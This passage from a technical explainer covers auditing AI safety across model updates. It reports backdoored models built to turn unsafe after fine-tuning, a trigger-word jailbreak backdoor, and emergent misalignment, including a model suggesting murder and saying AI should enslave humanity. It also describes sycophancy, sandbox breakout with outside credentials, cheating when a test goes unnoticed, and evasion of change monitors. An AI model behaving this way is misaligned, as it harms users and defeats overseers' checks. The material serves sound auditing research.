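The attempt failed at the smallest step size tested, 10⁻⁵. The Llama version prepared for this step size gave safe replies to only 54% of AdvBench requests before the update and 53% after it. An ordinary black-box test would have caught this model because it was openly unsafe from the start. Similarly, in a model with two weights, reaching an output of 0 with a step of 0.001 instead of 0.1 requires weights of 100 and 0.01, so a smaller step requires a more lopsided model. The theorem allows any degree of lopsidedness, but it is evidently hard to train a real model to behave in opposite ways at two nearby settings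 of its weights.

The models also failed after updates other than the one the researchers had prepared them for. The Llama version prepared for steps of 10⁻⁴ failed at every larger size they tried, up to 10⁻³. It also stayed unsafe through longer training, with its AdvBench score recovering only to 0.185 after 200 steps on the original Alpaca examples and to 0.317 after 200 steps on other Alpaca examples. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for ordinary fine-tuning runs of 2,000 steps. A deliberately prepared Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and between 56% and 95% afterwards, depending on the dataset, compared with 11% to 43% for the unmodified model.

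### Whether such models arise by accident

The findings so far show that fragile models can exist and that people can make them on purpose, but not how common they are. Bakman and colleagues doubt that ordinary training often produces models that fail after one harmless step. They think milder versions may well occur, such as models that fail after many harmless updates. Experiments on ordinary fine-tuning could test this.

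Some theoretical results support their doubt. Training the two-weight model with very small steps leaves w₁² − w₂² unchanged, so training that starts from two small weights of similar size can't arrive at (10, 0.1), where the difference is 99.99. Zhao and colleagues describe similar results for larger networks, in which training preserves the difference between the squared sizes of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights. They also cite work showing that large step sizes and the randomness of ordinary training tend to shrink such imbalances.

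Measurements on real models support the same conclusion. Kim checked eight public models and found that the paired blocks were already close to balance. Balancing them fully would take scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. In the two-weight example, a factor of 0.837 would change the output after one step from 0.9801 to about 0.979. But these figures compare only the overall sizes of the blocks, and the matrix A in the theorem can also rearrange weights in ways this comparison would miss. In addition, none of the eight models was a modern chatbot.

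Rescaling can also happen after training for legitimate reasons. Kim notes that some quantisation software evens out the weights in neighbouring layers, or moves scale from the activations into the weights, so that rounding does less damage. These operations don't change the model's function before rounding, but they can change how it reacts to later training. There is no evidence that they make a model so sensitive that a tiny update would drastically change its behaviour.

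The two-weight model also exaggerates the danger because its owner would notice that something had gone wrong. The step raised the loss on the update example itself from 0.005 to 0.405, and the next step would overshoot in the other direction. The owner would get this warning without running any safety test. In a wider network, however, the output for a forbidden input can change a lot while the outputs for the update examples barely change, so a smooth training run doesn't prove that the model is safe.

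How much an auditor should worry about the theorem therefore depends on where the model came from. As with the test-sorting model A*, clean replies don't change the odds that a model is robust rather than its fragile twin. If fragile twins arise only through sabotage, those odds depend mostly on how far the auditor trusts whoever trained the model. A vendor that fine-tunes a model it trained itself has little reason to suspect a fragile twin. A company that fine-tunes a model downloaded from an unknown account on a sharing site has much more reason, and a good safety score on the site should not reassure it about the fine-tuned version.

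### Testing again after the update

The theorem does not rule out testing model B. After one step, the unbalanced two-weight model returns 0, which a single query would reveal. Fragile Llama complied with more than nine in ten AdvBench requests after its update, so testing it on even 20 of them would almost certainly have exposed the change. Testing B on a fresh random sample of 3,000 prompts would give the auditor the same kind of bound for B as the original test gave for A.

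This works when the person who updates the model can also test it, and has time to do so before anyone relies on it. Customers who fine-tune a model for their own business may have neither the prompts nor the staff for a proper safety test. Systems that adjust their weights while working on a user's problem leave no time to run one. Someone with access to the weights could apply the update to a copy and test the result, but that goes beyond black-box testing of A (such methods are covered in "What evidence beyond outputs adds").

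A retest also covers only the version tested. If the vendor later fine-tunes B into a model C, B's clean result, like A's before it, does not show how the weights will react to the new dataset, so the auditor has to run the tests again on C.

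## How fine-tuning and routine updates change tested behaviour

Bakman and colleagues made their fragile models deliberately, but they suspected that ordinary training could produce milder cases. Researchers have looked for such cases by fine-tuning models on harmless data and testing them before and after. Most models refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. The drop ranges from nothing to more than 60 percentage points, and some models become safer.

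### The first experiments

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers sent each version of the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the researchers calculated the share that got a 5.

The first experiments were deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant replies cost less than $0.20 and raised its share of harmful replies from 1.8% to 88.8%. Five gradient steps on ten such examples raised Llama-2's share from 0.3% to 50%. Another dataset consisted of ten conversations in which the assistant called itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and cheerfully did harmless tasks. Nothing in them was overtly harmful, and OpenAI's content filter flagged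 none of them, but fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 0% to 87.3%.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, the public collections of everyday instructions that Bakman and colleagues later used. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 21.8%, but with 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the original figure.

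These percentages are failure rates on harmful requests, which are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one message in 1,000 in the vendor's log is a harmful request, and neither model fails on any other message. If model A fails on 5.5% of the harmful requests and model B on 31.8%, their overall failure rates are about 0.006% and 0.03%, both below the certified bound of 0.1%. A fresh random test of B with 3,000 prompts would have a 39% chance of finding no failures, because it would include only about three harmful requests. The certified bound could therefore still hold after an update that made the model nearly six times as likely to help with harmful requests. An auditor who cares about those requests has to test them separately and state a bound for them.

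### Later measurements

The effect also occurs in newer models. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four small open models on up to five kinds of harmless data, using LoRA and one pass through the data for each run. They averaged the models' refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. The table shows the average before fine-tuning and its change afterwards in percentage points.

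| Model | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the large ones probably aren't. The kind of data doesn't reliably predict the damage. Training on code hardly affected Qwen3-4B but left Llama-3.2-3B refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests. Maths did the least harm here, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that examples in mathematical formats were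 among the most harmful.

Fine-tuning on realistic business data can do as much damage. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes open chat models fine-tuned on 5,000 real customer-support messages about bookings. On average, the original models gave strong refusals to 42.6% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test set. After fine-tuning, this figure fell to single digits in some settings, and the drop was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal details.

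According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), several studies have found severe damage from fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples. A vendor can't prevent this by screening the data for harmful content, because the data contains none.

A model's ability scores often don't show that fine-tuning has made it less safe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning raised the success rate of AdvBench requests to Kimi-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, by 53 percentage points, while its accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only 5. In a case study by Seth and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%.

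Publicly released models show smaller losses on average. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the original and found an average loss of 4.9 points on a safety scale. One of the eight was the version from before Meta's safety training, which isn't a fine-tune of the original. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Individual models ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. The sample isn't representative of public models, because the researchers chose to include some that people had deliberately made unsafe. They found no average safety loss in a second family, based on Qwen3-1.7B.

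*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey so far, examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in safety test results in both directions, and the same model frequently improved on one test and got worse on another. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports that in three of four settings, fine-tuning worsened behaviours it was not meant to affect, and in the fourth it improved them.

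An auditor who knows only that the vendor has fine-tuned model A into model B should expect B to refuse less often than A, but can't say by how much. The evidence comes mostly from models with 1 to 8 billion weights and fairly short training runs, so it is a weaker guide to the largest commercial models, whose developers can mix safety examples into every update.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

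A common explanation is that safety behaviour depends on a small part of the weights, which other training overwrites. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing about 3% of a model's weights could destroy its safety behaviour while leaving it nearly as useful. Other researchers have found a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's activations that is strong when the model refuses. When Seth and colleagues removed this pattern from a small Qwen model while it was running, the model went from refusing all four test requests to refusing none. They also cite evidence that damage to the refusal direction correlates with the loss of safety after fine-tuning.

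This shows that refusals are easy to destroy if one knows where to cut, but not why training on recipes or loan decisions would cut there. Let r(θ) be a score for how strongly a model with weights θ refuses harmful requests, and let g be the gradient of the loss on the new task. A gradient step changes the weights by −αg, so to a first approximation the score changes by

−α∇r(θ) · g

This is large only if g and ∇r overlap. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a random update would mostly miss a small safety region. The explanation therefore also requires that ordinary training data pushes specifically against refusals.

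Fine-tuning on general instruction data plausibly pushes a model's weights in directions that also reduce refusals, since in nearly every example the assistant does what the user asks. In experiments by Seth and colleagues, it reduced refusals by 26 to 44 points, much more than fine-tuning on maths did. *SAFE-DRIFT* has more direct evidence of such overlap. It trained a model on medical exam questions, and most of the examples that improved the model's medical score also pushed its weights in directions that affected its truthfulness and social bias.

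Refusals may be especially vulnerable to further training because they depend on the first few words of a reply. Han and Takahashi list this "shallow" alignment among the leading explanations. A model usually refuses after opening with "I'm sorry" and helps after opening with "Of course", so training that makes "Of course" a more likely opening could undo refusals without changing much else. This fits the obedient-agent attack, in which ten examples trained the model to begin its replies that way.

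However, researchers dispute whether a separate safety region exists. Seth and colleagues note that Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, could not separate the weight changes that affect safety from those that affect ability. Wei and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could still remove safeguards when they kept the safety-critical weights from changing, so overwriting those weights can't be the whole explanation.

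Attempts at repair give only indirect evidence about the mechanism. One method takes the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and the same model without safety training, and adds a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model. Seth and colleagues used this to raise the refusal rate of a code-trained Llama-3.2-3B from 13.6% to 68%. But in a maths-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised refusals to 96.7%, well above the original 80.3%, so it did more than restore what the training had overwritten. In the medical case study, adding the difference at full strength cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%. Because a repair also changes the weights, the repaired model needs a new test.

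### Misbehaviour outside the training task

Fine-tuning can also cause problems that tests of refusal don't measure. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn about them. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

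The fine-tuned model also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. It told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a killer, and it said that AI should enslave humanity. On eight open-ended questions chosen to reveal such behaviour, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of cheating on tasks.

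These models typically still refuse explicit requests for harmful help. An auditor who reran AdvBench after the update could get nearly the same score as before, even though the model now gave dangerous advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful. By contrast, models trained to comply with harmful requests did so more often but did not show similar misalignment in other conversations.

To find out what caused the effect, Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but with user messages that asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class about security. That model did not become broadly misaligned. They concluded that the effect depends on the intention the examples suggest. A model trained on examples of an assistant secretly harming users may generalise to harming users in other ways.

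### Models that misbehave only near their training data

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisited that control experiment in *Conditional misalignment*. They retested GPT-4.1 after training on the educational version of the data, but added cues from the training prompts to the questions, and the model gave misaligned answers at a significant rate. The standard questions had not revealed this because they didn't resemble the training data.

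The researchers then built such a case by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. They asked the model pairs of questions that differed only in mentioning the sea or fish, and collected 100 answers to each question. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was the same as before fine-tuning.

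A second experiment mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt told the models to put their answers in a Python string, a piece of text in program code, the share was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code in the mix.

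Some models still misbehaved when prompts contained coding cues, even after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation had returned their behaviour on the standard questions to normal. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. Anthropic has used this method to train its own models. In the experiments, the models behaved well without the instruction, but the misalignment returned when prompts included it. Some harmless prompts with similar wording had the same effect, including ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

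Still, these remedies often removed misalignment from ordinary conversations and made it less frequent even when the cues were present. The experiments are small and artificial, and the eight questions invite bad answers, so 22.3% is not an estimate of how often a coding assistant would misbehave at work. But the experiments show why rerunning old prompts can be falsely reassuring. The auditor of model A chose prompts without knowing what data the vendor would later use to update it. If the updated model, B, misbehaves only on inputs that resemble that data, those prompts may contain none of the relevant cues. B's customers may send such inputs all the time, since a company that fine-tunes a model on code presumably wants help with code.

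An auditor who has the new training data can put each old question into the format of that data and compare the results. An auditor with only black-box access has to guess the format, and can miss a problem that somebody has hidden on purpose. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that ended in three "magic words" and to refuse them otherwise. The fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to 4.2% of requests without the words, not far from the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of requests with them.

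In a less contrived case, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to make it break fair-lending rules, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of replies that cited protected characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 24 prompts, in which case refusals would have fallen from two to none and replies citing protected characteristics would have risen from 16 to 23. The original model also handled these prompts badly. Even so, the general test gave almost no sign of a problem in the one area where customers would use the model.

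### Disagreement about the measurements

Researchers disagree about how much of the reported damage is real. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that earlier studies chose their training settings almost arbitrarily, so it is unclear whether the results apply to models that a practitioner would use. They fine-tuned four open models on five harmless datasets, trying four LoRA settings with each, and measured task accuracy and safety after every pass through the data. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources.

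Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then recovered. By the fifth pass, when accuracy was usually highest, two of the four models gave harmful replies about as often as before fine-tuning, and one gave fewer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became less safe on average. A study that stopped after one pass, as much of the earlier work did, would have measured the models near their worst. The researchers don't know why safety recovers.

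Whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model more or less harmful also depended on the test set and the judge. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful replies than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of requests with clearly harmful intent. One judge checked for harmful content and another for compliance with the request, and their scores for Llama-3.2-1B often moved in opposite directions during training. A reply can comply with a risky request by giving safe, general information, which counts as a failure under the second judge but not the first.

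A model can refuse less often and still produce less harmful text, which may explain why two studies of Qwen3-4B appear to contradict each other. Seth and colleagues found that its refusal rate fell by 4.6 points after training on maths, which suggests it became slightly less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that its share of harmful replies fell from 27% to 8.5% after training on school maths problems, which suggests it became much safer. Both findings could be correct, since the studies used different measures, prompts and training settings.

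A more basic problem is that some fine-tuned models stop making sense. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered a harmful request with a single letter. The judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with such a request. As a result, Qwen3-4B's apparent rate of harmful replies reached 48.7%, and the larger Qwen3-8B's rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend that testers always report perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, because a high value can reveal such gibberish.

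Studies that count refusals could also overstate the losses if they treat incoherent replies as lost refusals. In the medical case study by Seth and colleagues, the fine-tuned model responded to a question about stealing controlled drugs by repeating a stock sentence about regulations, which neither refused the request nor helped with it. But the same model also started to answer requests such as how to make illegal substances, so harmful replies replaced at least some of the lost refusals. Betley and colleagues counted only coherent misaligned answers when they tracked a Qwen model through training.

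I think this criticism undermines precise estimates of the damage more than the general finding that updates change tested behaviour. If the change is positive or negative depending on the judge and the prompts, a developer cannot assume it was zero.

### Updates by the original developer

Developers of commercial models test their updates before release, but they can only test for problems they have thought of. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was very sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

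In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the evaluation and trial results. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited it.

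The test results may have been accurate, but they measured properties other than flattery. Users in the trial may even have preferred the flattering model, since people tend to like flattery. More test users would not have solved that problem. OpenAI needed a test that counted flattering answers as failures.

Updates can also make a model much safer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested three Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Relying on the Mythos 5 result would therefore overestimate the rate of this behaviour in Mythos 5.2 by a factor of more than twelve.

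Part of that improvement could come from the newer version recognising tests better, which can distort a comparison between versions. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated less often than Fable 5.1 whether or not the prompt revealed that it was a test, but revealing this doubled the gap from 23 to 46 percentage points.

### An unchanged average

Even if an update leaves the failure rate exactly where it was, the model may fail on different prompts. Let b be the share of prompts on which A succeeds and B fails, and c the share on which A fails and B succeeds. The failure rate then changes by

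b − c

which is zero whenever the two are equal. Suppose A and B each fail on 60 of the same 3,000 prompts, but only 20 of those prompts are the same for both. The score is 98% before and after the update. Yet 40 answers that used to be right are now wrong, and a customer who depends on one of them has a worse product.

The average score limits how many answers can have gone from right to wrong. If both versions fail on 2% of prompts, at most 2% of answers can have changed this way. If both score 80% on an ability test, up to 20% of answers could have gone from right to wrong while as many went the other way. For a safety test with a very low failure rate, the main danger is that a few new failures are much more serious than the old ones. For example, a model could keep the same score if it stopped giving clumsy medical advice but started giving instructions for making a poison.

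Averages over several tests or questions can hide larger changes. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, and the average of the seven sets used by Seth and colleagues does not show this gap. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem within a single test. As the share of insecure code in its training data grew, GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers on average to prompts with coding cues, but for a question about what it would wish for, the rate rose and then fell. Removing some of the insecure code could therefore improve the average while making the answers to that question worse.

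To find such changes, an auditor has to keep the result for every prompt and compare the versions prompt by prompt. Because a model's replies are random, some results will differ by chance. If a model had a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, two runs of the same 3,000 prompts would give different verdicts on about 59 of them, even without an update. The auditor can tell real changes from chance by sending each prompt many times. With 30 replies, a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once, and a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 96% chance. Doing this for 3,000 prompts and two versions means judging 180,000 replies, so an auditor might reserve it for the prompts where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

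## Detecting changed weights and reusing old test results

A certificate for model A is useful to customers only while their replies still come from A. The vendor may have replaced A with B under the same product name, or a reseller may be running a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) describes the resale of access to language models, where the price gap between flagship and budget models gives resellers a reason to substitute a budget model for a flagship one.

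Someone who has the weights can check them with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one digit of one weight produces a different string. If A's certificate includes the hash of its weights, anyone with a copy of the file can quickly confirm that it is the certified version. But most customers of commercial models never receive the file. They send prompts to the provider's machines and get text back, so without the provider's help they can check the model only through its replies.

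### Comparing two sets of replies

Benchmark scores are a crude check, because two models can get the same score with different answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the replies themselves. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
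2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and the same number from the service under suspicion.
3. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Add the average agreement within the trusted set to the average agreement within the suspect set, and subtract twice the average agreement between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.
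5. Shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

The test detected quantised and watermarked versions of five open models with a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical change about three times in four. It was much weaker against the mildest quantisation. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts were Wikipedia passages. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave replies that did not match those from Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

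### Tracking probabilities

A check that costs a dollar becomes expensive when run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by requesting a single token and reading the log probabilities that some services report for the most likely next tokens. These are the logarithms of the probabilities from which the software samples, and they carry much more information than the chosen token alone.

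The numbers fluctuate slightly even if nothing has changed, partly because the provider's machines process each request together with other customers' requests. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Send the prompt "x" several times (ten in the main experiments), ask for one token each time, and record the reported log probabilities.
2. Do the same later.
3. Average each token's log probability within each batch, giving ā₁ for the first batch and ā₂ for the second.
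4. Calculate S, the mean of |ā₁ − ā₂| over all n tokens that appeared in either batch:

S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|

5. Shuffle the records between the batches, as in the test by Gao and colleagues, to see how large S would be by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some versions differed from the original by one step of fine-tuning on one example. They measured accuracy as the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for comparing answers to 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions, and $146 with the test by Gao and colleagues.

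All three methods had trouble with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small addition to the weights. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far. A real LoRA run usually takes more and larger steps than these, so it should be easier to detect. But an auditor can't rule out a small LoRA update just because a monitor detects no change.

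The researchers also checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. Almost all affected open models, whose users might expect the published weights to stay the same. The changes are unconfirmed because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. Two providers replied to the researchers' questions but would not give details.

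### Services that return only text

Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, reported log probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the text. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. If g is the gap between the two tokens' scores and T is the sampling temperature, the model picks the first token with probability

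1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When two tokens are exactly tied, the gap g is 0 and each has a 50% probability. Suppose an update shifts the gap to 0.01. At a temperature of 0.001, the favored token's probability rises to 99.995%, so a customer who used to see both tokens now almost always sees the same one. If the gap had been 1 before the update, the model would have picked the same token before and after, and the customer would not have noticed the change.

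Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round their numbers, and the researchers found ties easily. They sent short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept the ones whose replies differed. This worked for 78% of 131 commercial services. To monitor a service, they recorded 50 replies to each of five such prompts and later compared them with three new replies to each. The method had an accuracy of 0.9 on altered open models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. A 23-day trial on 53 services found eight lasting changes. The provider's public log confirmed one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights had started going to a different model with 14 billion.

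Sensitive detectors also react to changes that customers may not care about, such as new serving software. Other methods aim to identify the model while tolerating such changes. *KBF* identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions in its trial and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, although a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Legitimate changes of settings tend to shift all replies a little, while partial substitution adds individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features such as vocabulary and emotional tone across large collections of generated text.

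A dishonest provider could defeat many of these checks by recognising the monitor's prompts and sending them to the old model, much as the test-sorting model A* does with an auditor's prompts. A prompt consisting of a single "x", sent every hour, is easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues reply that getting caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

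### Evidence from the provider

A provider can use hardware attestation to provide evidence of which model it runs. A processor that contains a secret key measures what has been loaded into it and signs the result. A customer can then check the signature and compare the measurement with the one in the certificate. The measurement has to include both the weights and the program that runs them, and the customer has to trust the maker of the processor.

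Cryptographers have also developed ways to prove that a reply came from particular weights. Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is too slow for a busy service. Another scheme, TOPLOC, needs less computation and checks a compact record of the model's calculations. Both need the provider's cooperation, but a regulator or a large customer could demand that in a contract.

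### What an alarm means

None of these checks measures safety. Bakman and colleagues updated an unmodified Llama and a fragile one, and only the fragile one became unsafe, but a sensitive monitor would probably have raised the same alarm for both. The size of the alarm would also be a poor guide to safety, because a change in the model's general style can alter every reply without making any of them unacceptable.

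An alarm means that the certificate may no longer describe the model in service. The auditor can then rerun the whole test or find out how much of the old result still applies.

### From A's failure rate to B's

Assume for now that each model always gives the same output to the same input. Let r_A and r_B be the failure rates of A and B on the distribution D, and let d be the share of inputs from D on which their outputs differ. Take any input on which B fails. If A gives the same output, A fails on it as well, and such inputs make up at most r_A of D. If A gives another output, the input is among the share d. Therefore

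r_B ≤ r_A + d

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a slightly more general version and traces the idea back at least to 2004. The inequality holds after an update of any size. It doesn't conflict with the theorem that black-box testing of A cannot certify A's successors, because measuring d requires running B.

The auditor of model A can estimate d by drawing 3,000 new prompts from D, sending each to both models, and comparing the outputs without judging them. If 30 pairs differ, the observed share is 1%, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.35%. Adding A's bound of 0.1% gives a bound for B of roughly 1.5%, about 15 times the original. If no pair differs, the bound on d is 0.1%, and the bound for B is 0.2%.

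That is worse than the 0.1% from a fresh clean test of B on 3,000 prompts, because the auditor has to allow for bad luck in two samples. The combined bound also has a lower confidence level. Each of its two parts has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the sum has a risk of up to 10%. To keep 95% confidence in the sum, the auditor can calculate each part at 97.5%, which raises the combined bound to about 1.55% with 30 differences and 0.25% with none.

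A program can compare two outputs almost instantly, while an expert may need several minutes to judge one carefully. The auditor can therefore compare outputs on far more prompts than an expert could judge. If 30,000 new prompts produce no difference, the bound for B falls to 0.11%. More prompts bring it closer to A's own 0.1%, but never below it.

The auditor can lower the bound for B by judging only the outputs that differ, because a different output matters only if it is unacceptable. If all 30 of B's new outputs are acceptable, the share of prompts on which B gives a different and unacceptable output is at most 0.1%, and the bound drops from 1.5% to 0.2%.

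The auditor may also have kept A's replies to the original 3,000 prompts, along with the verdicts. Where B gives an identical reply, the old verdict applies, so the auditor only needs to judge the remaining replies. This is a complete test of B, so the auditor does not have to add bounds, but it is valid only if the vendor has neither trained B on those prompts nor used them to choose B from several candidates. New prompts avoid that problem, but A must still be available to answer them, and vendors often withdraw old versions.

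### When replies are random

Chatbots don't meet the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. Two long replies from the same model to the same prompt will usually differ in wording, so d would be close to 100% even without an update, and the bound would be useless. Dima and colleagues cite a study of code generation in which 60 to 70% of tasks had no identical test outputs across repeated requests to the same model.

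The inequality still holds if probabilities take the place of outputs. For a prompt x, let v(x) be the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B assign to any set of replies. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. The unacceptable replies are one such set, so

p_B(x) ≤ p_A(x) + v(x)

where p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the two models' chances of an unacceptable reply. Averaging over D gives r_B ≤ r_A + v, with v the average distance.

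An auditor can't estimate v from a few samples per prompt, because a long reply has too many possible wordings. But someone who controls the sampling software can run both models with the same random numbers, which usually makes them choose the same token when their probabilities are similar. The share of prompts that then get different replies is at least v, and it can serve as d in the original inequality.

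Even so, small differences add up over a long reply. If the two models would choose different tokens only once in 1,000 times, 500-token replies would differ 39% of the time. Most of those differences might be harmless changes of wording, but under the inequality, each one counts as a possible new failure. The inequality is much more useful for systems with short outputs, such as a filter that labels messages as allowed or forbidden.

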